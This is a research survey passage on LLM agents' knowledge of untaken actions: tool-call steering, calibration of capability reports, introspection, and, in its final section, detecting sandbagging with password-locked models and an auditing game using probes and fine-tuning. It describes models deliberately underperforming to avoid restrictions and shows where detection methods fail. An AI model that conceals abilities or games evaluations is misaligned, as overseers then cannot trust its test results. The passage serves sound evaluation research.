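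A fair test would use requests for which the same model sometimes calls a tool and sometimes doesn't, depending only on random sampling in its reasoning. The activations before the reasoning would be identical either way, so no probe of them could predict whether the model will call the tool in a given run. A probe could at best predict how often the model calls it, as Zur and colleagues' probe did for Llama's answers.

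### Why one edit works and another fails

Okcu and colleagues got almost no effect from adding a vector, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues changed up to 79% of decisions. The two groups used different models, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its design would need another technique. Several other differences between the studies could also explain the results.

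The effect of an edit may depend on where it is made. Okcu and colleagues edited the end of the reasoning but not the words that then forced an answer, so at those words the model could still draw on all the earlier, unedited text. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the best site in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", where the first led to a tool call and the second did not. Patching worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last token produced a tool call every time.

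Adding a vector at that site also changed every decision in the test pairs, but Gong and colleagues had kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. In long customer-service tasks with many tools, the same vector removed 36.7% of calls and added calls in 70% of the turns that had none. A random vector had almost no effect.

The strength of the edit also matters. When Esakkiraja and colleagues tripled the size of the vector, new calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call rose from 16% to 62%. An edit that fails at one strength could succeed at another, although a very large edit may just damage the model.

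The same information may also be present in many places. By the end of its reasoning, an agent may have written five times that the way up is clear. An edit to 12 tokens leaves the other statements unchanged, whereas transplanted text replaces all of them. Arghal and colleagues found that patching single layers had no effect but patching all layers together did, which fits this explanation.

Finally, the researchers edited different properties. Whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no decision, and one general tendency may govern it across many requests. Gong and colleagues found that the fixed text around a request (instructions, tool descriptions and a template for writing calls) made a call likely, with an average probability of 0.85 for neutral requests. The template mattered most, and calls nearly disappeared without it. Verbs such as "discuss" reduced the probability to 0.004. In such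 cases the unchosen call is the model's default, which must be suppressed for the model to answer in words. There may be no similar default for "up", since the best direction depends on the grid.

The number of options alone can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues steered models among 15 tools and got the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. They built a vector for each tool by averaging activations from a few requests that called for it. To switch a model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' vectors. At the last layer, adding this difference may only raise the score of the tool's name. When they removed the part that does so from the vector in the middle layers, at least 92% of the switches remained. But steering never worked between tools as similar as "send email" and "send message", and moves in a grid could be hard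 to separate for the same reason.

### Experiments that would separate these explanations

A tester can find out whether steering acts through the reasoning text by reusing that text without steering. The tester takes 100 requests for which the model normally makes no call and saves the model's reasoning on each, once with the steering vector and once without. The unsteered model then receives each saved text and writes an answer. In half the runs, the tester adds the vector only while the model is answering. If steering originally produced 60 calls, the two extreme results would look like this.

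| Saved reasoning | Vector at the answer | Calls if steering acts only through the text | Calls if it acts only on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | Yes | 0 | 60 |
| Steered | No | 60 | 0 |
| Steered | Yes | 60 | 60 |

A second experiment would have one model make both kinds of decision. The tester could add a hint tool to the grid of Okcu and colleagues, so that on every turn the agent decides whether to ask for a hint and which way to move. The tester would build a vector for each decision by the same method and add both at the same sites and strengths. If only the hint vector worked, the property being edited would explain the difference. If both failed at the end of the reasoning but worked when added throughout, the explanation would be either the site or the many copies of the information. To tell which, the tester could delete all but the last 12 tokens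 of the reasoning and repeat the edit. If the edit then worked, the earlier text had been preventing it from changing the action.

All the vectors discussed here push an agent toward an action. To test whether an agent's representation of where an unchosen action leads affects its choice, a tester would have to change that representation, which none of these vectors does. Suppose a wall blocks a short route upward and the agent takes a longer one to the right. The tester would alter only the part of the activations that encodes the wall, so that the agent represents the short route as open. An agent that compares routes should then go up, but it should still go right after an equally large edit to the encoding of a wall that affects neither route.

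Arghal and colleagues have published their data and trained probes, which would be a good starting point. Only their non-linear probe decodes the map well, so the tester would have no single vector to add to the agent's activations and would have to search for a small change to them that alters the probe's output for one square.

A version of the test that changes only the text is easier to run. The tester inserts "the square above is open" in place of a sentence that names the correct move, once where the opening would create a shorter route and once where it would only lead to a dead end. An agent that uses the information to compare routes should switch routes only in the first case, while one that follows the last direction it reads would go up in both.

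## Checking an agent's statements about what it can do

The most direct way to find out what an agent knows about an action it hasn't taken is to ask it. A user can ask a language-model agent whether it could do a task, then have it try the task to check the answer. Even if the answers are usually right, the agent may not have worked out in advance how its attempt would go, because some ways of getting them right involve no representation of the attempt.

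Here, "I could do X" means the agent would probably succeed if it tried. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the task is feasible at all, given the available information and environment.

### Three routes to a true report

Suppose the right-hand corridor crosses a ledge, and an agent at the junction reports that it could get across. The report is true, because the agent would succeed nine times in ten if it tried.

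The agent may have based its statement on a prediction of its own attempt. If it made that prediction by simulating the crossing step by step, it represents the branch. But it may have only a number, such as a success rate of 0.9 learned long ago, with no information about what crossing involves, just as an agent can store the value of "right" without storing where the corridor leads.

An agent may also be repeating a description of itself from its prompt or its training. If the prompt calls it an agile robot that can cross ledges, its report that it can cross one is true because whoever wrote the prompt was right. Or it may rely on general knowledge about robots. If most robots can cross a particular ledge, an agent that assumes it is typical will usually be right.

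The agent may also have recently tried the action. If it crossed the ledge a minute ago, it can answer correctly just by remembering that it did.

### Accuracy and honesty

A report is accurate if it matches the agent's ability and honest if it matches the agent's own estimate of that ability. Deliberately understating the estimate is therefore dishonest, as is overstating it. An agent that falls on nine of ten crossings, but has stored a success rate of 0.9 and reports that, is honest but inaccurate. If an agent crosses safely nine times in ten but has wrongly stored a success rate of 0.1, and it claims it can cross because the user seems to want that answer, the claim is dishonest and accurate only by luck.

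Comparing an agent's statements about what it can do with its results measures only the accuracy of those statements. To judge honesty, a tester needs separate evidence of what the agent believes, such as whether it will bet on its own success. This evidence can conflict with what the agent reports. For example, one agent correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

An inaccurate report can be mistaken for a lie. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered a question about brown, fibrous coal (lignite), but denied knowing the answer when asked whether it knew. The model may have responded to the second question without retrieving the answer to the first, in which case it was wrong about what it knew but wasn't hiding anything.

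### Scoring ten predictions

Suppose an agent with a web browser states its chance of success on ten tasks and then attempts them all. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Needs the browser | Stated chance | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 0.8 | No |
| 5 | Yes | 0.6 | No |
| 6 | No | 0.9 | Yes |
| 7 | No | 0.8 | Yes |
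| 8 | No | 0.7 | No |
| 9 | No | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 | No | 0.5 | No |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it gives a 0.8 chance of success. This agent's stated chances average 0.75 and it succeeded on 60% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 0.15. Nearly all the error comes from the tasks it was less sure about. On the six tasks rated 0.8 or 0.9, the average stated chance was 0.85 and the agent succeeded on five (0.83). On the other four, the average was 0.60 and it succeeded on one (0.25). Weighting the gap in each group by its share of the tasks gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.35 ≈ 0.15.

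Discrimination is an agent's ability to tell the tasks it can do from those it can't. AUROC measures this as the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success a higher chance, with ties counted as half. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher stated chance in 19 pairs and ties in 3, so the AUROC is (19 + 1.5) / 24 ≈ 0.85.

An agent can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If this agent gave every task a 0.6 chance of success, which matches its actual success rate, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than random guessing. Subtracting 0.15 from every stated chance would remove its average overconfidence and leave its AUROC at 0.85. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects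 both measures. Lower scores are better, and this agent scores 0.20, compared with 0.24 for one that always states 0.6.

None of these scores shows which route the reports came from.

### Changing the ability but not the description

To check whether an agent's statements come from a description of its abilities or from the abilities themselves, a tester can change what the agent is able to do, leave the description alone, and ask again. Suppose the tester removes the browser, and the agent now fails tasks 1 to 5 while its other results stay the same. An agent that repeats the description will state the same chances of success as before. An agent whose reports follow its ability might lower its stated chances for those five tasks to 0.1.

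| Without the browser | Average stated chance | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its description | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Report follows its ability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

How the tester removes the browser affects what the agent's report shows. If the prompt lists the agent's tools and the browser disappears from the list, the agent can infer that five tasks have become impossible, so its report may match its ability simply because it read the prompt. Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a related design in FeasiGen, which, according to *Agentic Self-Awareness*, removes tools that otherwise solvable tasks need. If the tester leaves the list unchanged and secretly disconnects the browser, the agent can't know until a call fails. If its report changes only after that, the agent learned about the missing browser by trying to use it.

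Training a skill into or out of the network avoids both problems. The agent's computations change but the prompt doesn't, so a second model can't detect the change by reading the prompt. The training examples must not mention the skill, or they would give the agent a new description of it. The tester should also give a copy of the agent the same amount of unrelated training, to check whether any training disturbs its reports. A useful reverse test is to leave the agent's ability unchanged, tell it that it can't cross ledges, and see whether it repeats the claim.

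*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) studied models that had been trained to forget particular knowledge. One training method erased the knowledge well, yet the models rarely recognised that it was gone. Training models to answer "I don't know" seemed to help, but in multiple-choice tests much of the improvement depended on that option always being in the same position.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a model to predict whether it will succeed at a task may change its ability to do the task. A tester who trains a model this way has to measure that ability again afterward.

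### Knowing which questions one can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) published an early and influential study of such predictions, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a language model an extra output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before the model proposes any answer. To train this output, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the target.

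On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864. Without training on the other tasks, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing passages of text. Its stated probabilities were often badly calibrated on these tasks.

The model's prediction also changed when its ability changed. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it could answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Nobody had told the model that it could now answer, but it might have raised its estimate just by detecting that the article was relevant, without representing itself answering "Idaho".

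Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, so they took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, A and B, and compared them on questions that only one of them got right.

| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's predicted chance of success was slightly higher on the questions it could answer, by only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so the predictions contain some information about the particular model. But on the questions where general difficulty is least useful for predicting success, the models lose most of their ability to distinguish the questions they can answer from those they can't.

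In another comparison, both models were trained to predict B's success. B reached an AUROC of 0.872, and A reached 0.846. When both were trained to predict A's success, each scored 0.863. Any advantage a model had in predicting its own success was therefore small.

### Betting on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models in the Claude family were better at making this distinction, but those in the Llama and GPT families were not consistently better. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current.

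The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning for this experiment and the next. Otherwise a model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate, which would then have described an attempt the model had already made instead of predicting one.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from experience. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Half of the tasks were ones it could solve, so its expected profit per offer is

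0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

A model that accepts everything earns 0.5 × (1 − 1) = $0. One that accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the others earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = $0.20.

Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it profit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve. That ability, measured by AUROC, did not improve. At the end, all models still put their average chance of success above 0.5, although they had been failing half the time.

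Models also got feedback only on the tasks they accepted, so they never found out whether they could have done the ones they declined. The same gap in feedback leaves agents poorly informed about actions they don't take.

The choice of tasks limits what these results show about self-knowledge. To use the same offers for nearly every model, Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed. A model that perfectly estimated general difficulty would therefore have earned the maximum profit, even without knowing how its own abilities differed from those of the others.

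The same experiment offers some evidence on honesty. Each model's decisions closely followed a threshold: it accepted offers when its stated chance was high enough and declined the rest. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reliably report their confidence. However, the required format put the stated chance immediately before the decision, so a model may have made its decision fit the number it had just written. Asking for the number and the decision in separate copies of the conversation would be a better test.

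### Estimates during a long task

In a third experiment, the models worked on 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates didn't improve substantially as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to improve as the models got to know the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. After submitting their work, four of ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures than they had been after their first tool call.

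The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Models with written reasoning did no better than those without it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) similarly found that agents were less well calibrated after carrying out a task than before it. Trying a task therefore makes an agent's report reliable only if the agent finds out whether the attempt worked. An agent that has written a repair but hasn't seen the test results must judge mainly from its own work, and Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to find their own answers plausible.

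Comparing several attempts at the same task is a more demanding test of an agent's confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asked agents for their confidence at each step of simulated household tasks. For two untrained agents, confidence in the first few steps predicted success well across different tasks, with AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.830. The AUROCs fell to 0.606 and 0.456 for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, where 0.5 is chance. The agents' confidence therefore helped predict which tasks they would complete but gave almost no indication of which attempts at a task were going well.

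Over all steps, the agents' confidence was better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, with AUROCs of 0.651 and 0.653. But the number of steps taken separated them better still, with AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.683. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent could score above chance by lowering its confidence over time without checking its progress. Poor separation at the very start doesn't show a flaw in the agents, because attempts that begin from the same input differ only by chance.

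### Predicting one's own answers

In all of these experiments, a model can do fairly well by judging the task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about things that depend more on the particular model. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

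Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of prompts.

| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
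| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being generally more capable. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The result most relevant to unchosen actions is that Llama could be trained to estimate the probabilities of answers it was less likely to give. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated self-prediction would give "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a test like this, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while a model trained to predict another model reached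 only 21.3. Llama's self-predictions were calibrated even for its second and third most likely answers, although the training examples contained only the most likely one.

Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that could predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. We would expect this result if the predictions depend on the model's current tendencies, and it is hard to explain if they repeat a stored description. It is weaker evidence than the first comparison because no second model received the same additional training.

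They suggest that the model simulates itself, first computing that it would write "Fuji" and then finding the second letter. If so, it represents an answer that it never writes. This would also explain why the trained models failed to predict some of their own behavior. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character of a story, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. A model can't generate a whole story internally before writing its first word. Training also didn't consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

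The models also were not always better than other models at predicting their own behavior. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway its answer, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

### Is the advantage really self-knowledge?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can simply because the two models differ. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, they measured which sentence a model made more probable and asked the model which was better English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly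 identical model.

There was no such advantage. Even the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when models chose between two possible next words.

These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before such training, so the two sets of results are compatible. The disagreement is about what the advantage after training means. The experiment with changed behaviour supports Binder and colleagues' interpretation, but their main comparison would have been fairer with a near twin as the second model. If a near twin did just as well, that would be evidence only against a model having special access to itself. It wouldn't settle whether either model represents an answer it doesn't give, because the twin might succeed by simulating what it would write itself.

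A second objection concerns what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. One of their examples is a model inferring its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, from a sentence it has just written. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues reply that an outsider could make the same inference. For them, introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

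In the paper's experiments, models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. But temperature is a difficult case for self-report, because software normally applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the setting isn't in the activations that produce the sentence. The paper acknowledges that Binder's results are evidence of privileged access in larger models with training.

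*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how a model's self-report can look like evidence of special access to its own internal state when the answer can be guessed from the prompt. In one earlier experiment, Llama 3 70B had to predict which of three groups it fell into on a measure of how strongly its activations favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory one in the prompt. It was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

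They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations. Binder's result doesn't show that models do this, because a model could simulate its answer using the same processing that normally produces it. But that simulation would be enough for the question of untaken actions.

Researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, while *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes the question as debated and takes no position on whether models without special training have such access.

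### What a true report requires

A model can correctly report "I could do X" without representing doing X. It can earn the maximum profit in Barkan's contracts just by judging which tasks are easy, and noticing a relevant article in the prompt could explain the rise in Kadavath's rodeo example. The reports in these experiments are informative about success, but they give no evidence that the model represented the code or answer it would produce.

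A model's internal states can contain an estimate of success before it attempts a task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only the prompt's length. A strong predictor given the full text of the task, or a probe on a second model, would be a much better control than length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes were worse at similar predictions when the model reasoned at length. A non-linear probe recovered some of the loss on one measure, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

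Probes can also detect whether an agent needs a tool. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), this information is present even when the agent doesn't act on it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating the need for a tool as a fixed property of the request. A weaker model needs a calculator to multiply large numbers that a stronger model can multiply reliably without one. If the labels ignore this difference, a probe can succeed by recognising arithmetic instead of detecting what the model can do unaided.

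Binder's experiments give the best evidence that a report can depend on a represented action, but only for answers about a word long. An agent can't simulate 70 tool calls this way before making the first one. If it writes out a plan, the tester can read the represented actions in the text. Otherwise, its report must depend on something less detailed, such as an overall estimate of success.

Binder and colleagues give only behavioural evidence for self-simulation. *Me, Myself, and π* also reports evidence from inside models, and attributes introspective reasoning to what it calls attention diffusion. To test directly whether a report depends on a simulated answer, a tester could use the mountain example, look for a representation of "Fuji" in the activations while the model works out the second letter, and replace it with one of "Everest". If the model then answers "v", its report depends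 on a representation of an answer it never wrote.

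## Detecting abilities that an agent conceals

An agent that crosses the ledge safely nine times in ten might turn back during a test and report that it can't get across. Its score and its report would agree, but both would be misleading. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberately underperforming in a test or understating an ability. Sandbagging matters because developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding which safeguards a model needs.

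### Three readings of a poor score

Suppose a coding agent has to find a hidden file on each of ten computers and fails on seven. It may lack the skill. It may have the skill but never think of the approach that works, such as searching the deleted files. Or it may know what to do and choose not to do it. A tester can't distinguish these explanations by listing the available actions, because the search command was available on all seven computers. The tester can distinguish them with other tests, at least in simple cases.

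| Test | Can't do it | Doesn't think of it | Chooses not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the approach in the prompt | Still fails | Succeeds | Could go either way |
| Train on one solved example | Little change | Large gain | Usually a large gain |
| Change what a high score leads to | No change | No change | Score may change |
| Look for the right step in the activations | Absent | Absent | Present, if the agent worked it out |

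The third test gives the most direct evidence of a choice. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. It also wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

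A score below chance can also be evidence that an agent is concealing an ability. An agent that guesses on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting 10 or fewer. An agent that scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and avoids them. But a score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging, and an agent that says it can't do a task may be honestly mistaken.

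### Models with a known hidden ability

To test a detection method, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. One way is to instruct an ordinary model to underperform, which van der Weij and colleagues first demonstrated in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the model was told to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It then missed questions that it readily answered under control instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively on request, but it is little evidence that it would do so without being asked. The instruction is also in the prompt, where a probe could detect it.

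In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model with 1 billion unless it received the password. Researchers can measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

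Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might still elicit it.

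They then trained the locked models further on correct solutions, without the password. This is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. One program can't teach a model to code, so a large gain from one example must come mostly from an ability the model already had.

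Training recovered more of the hidden ability when the examples were better. Training the locked models on a weaker model's answers raised their performance above that model's, but not to its full level. When the researchers lacked high-quality examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability if the examples it started from were good enough. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, sometimes even those locked with a different password.

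### An auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find such models without being told which they were. The UK AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered general reasoning, science questions, coding, computer security and tic-tac-toe.

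Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. The other three models were benign, but two had unusual habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. These habits tested whether the blue team would mistake odd behavior for concealment. For comparison, the team also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign.

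In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages are the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
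| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with language switching | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Its success with Oak in the first phase was partly luck, because the team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, and 75% confident about the security tasks, where it was. These percentages may be higher than the team's real confidence, because to win, the team had to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one.

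Most of the errors in the first phase came from behavioural tests. The blue team and its automated tools searched the transcripts for implausible mistakes but found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and the team said Cedar was the only model it would deploy. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook its ordinary incompetence for concealment. One automated report listed Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to a half.

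Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Oak gained 8 points on the security tasks, but benign models also improved, sometimes in response to irrelevant text, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team found no principled way to tell suspicious gains from ordinary ones.

These methods had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. A method that works on one set of test models may therefore fail on another.

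### Training on one solved example

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained every model except Yew on one correct solution from a stronger model, then tested each one on the same kind of task. Cedar improved most on the tasks where it had been holding back most, and after training it always scored higher than it had with the password. These results raised the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

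The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or train Oak on a security task. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a security task after the game, and its score rose by about 35 points. Oak's password restores only 13 points, so someone judging by the training gain would correctly conclude that Oak has a hidden ability but greatly overestimate its size.

Benign models also improved: Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. This may be partly because the team kept the training stage with the highest score. Scores vary by chance, so picking the best of several inflates the gain for every model. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always responded the same way, and a model could win by copying the example move for move. That gain comes from learning the solution, so it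 is not evidence that the model was hiding anything.

The blue team also checked whether training on one task improved performance on another, hoping that this would happen only in sandbagging models. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its score on the security tasks by 17 points. But training the benign comparison model on one solved coding task raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on reasoning itself did. Oak hardly improved on its security tasks after training on other tasks. A tester therefore has to train the model on the task being tested.

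Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely include this training when they test for dangerous abilities. Training removes underperformance whatever its cause, so a tester who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't have to decide between the second and third readings. They also want better detection methods, because developers still need to know whether their models are deceiving them.

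For open-ended work, such as research, nobody may be able to supply the correct examples that the recommendation requires. The evidence is also limited, because both sandbagging models came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and only one blue team took part. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform strategically.

### What the probes detected

The probes did better than the behavioural tests in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on their results. To train a probe, the team told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, then added a true or false statement. The probe learned to tell the two kinds of activations apart, and the team then applied it to the model's activations during the tests. Cedar scored high across many tasks, more consistently than any other model.

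The probes also gave false positives here. Double negatives and repeated answer options triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with the larger, more varied set that Taylor and colleagues used later. As a positive control, the blue team instructed each model to underperform and checked that its probe scores rose. Oak's did not, so the team disregarded that probe. This was the right decision, because later analysis showed that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

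A high probe score could have several causes. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list. It gave the correct answer, 11, when it had the password, and answered 8 when it didn't. When it wrote 8, its activations might have contained the correct answer, or only an intention to underperform. The probe could also have responded to the wrong answer, to a difference in the prompt, or to a general effect of Cedar's training.

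Comparing Cedar with the original Llama model can't separate these causes, because the two had different training. Comparing Cedar with and without its password is more useful, because the network is the same. Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were higher without the password, even after accounting for which answers were correct, so Cedar's training history and wrong answers probably don't fully explain the scores. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

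The prompts still differ by the password itself. A third run with a string that looks like the password but unlocks nothing could show whether this difference matters.

| Text added to the prompt | Cedar's performance | Score if the probe follows underperformance | Score if the probe follows the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | High | High |
| Password | Strong | Low | Low |
| Similar string | Weak | High | Low |

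Cedar also writes differently without its password, because it imitates a weaker model. A tester could control for this by having Cedar read the same solution with and without the password and comparing the probe's scores on that text.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on transcripts of the small Llama model either following instructions to underperform or answering normally. Such a probe might learn to recognise the instruction. Cedar received no such instruction, yet the probe scored it higher than the small model on the security tasks and tic-tac-toe, so the probe must have picked up something else too. Cedar was also sandbagging on general reasoning, but the probe did not detect it. The probe gave Oak the same scores with and without its password.

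None of these probes tests whether Cedar represents the 11. To find out, a tester could take questions that Cedar answers correctly only with its password, and train a probe to pick the correct answer from activations recorded without the password. The same kind of probe on the small Llama model, given the same text, would show how much of the answer can be recovered from a weak model's activations. If the probe on Cedar did clearly better, Cedar's activations would contain correct answers that it doesn't give.

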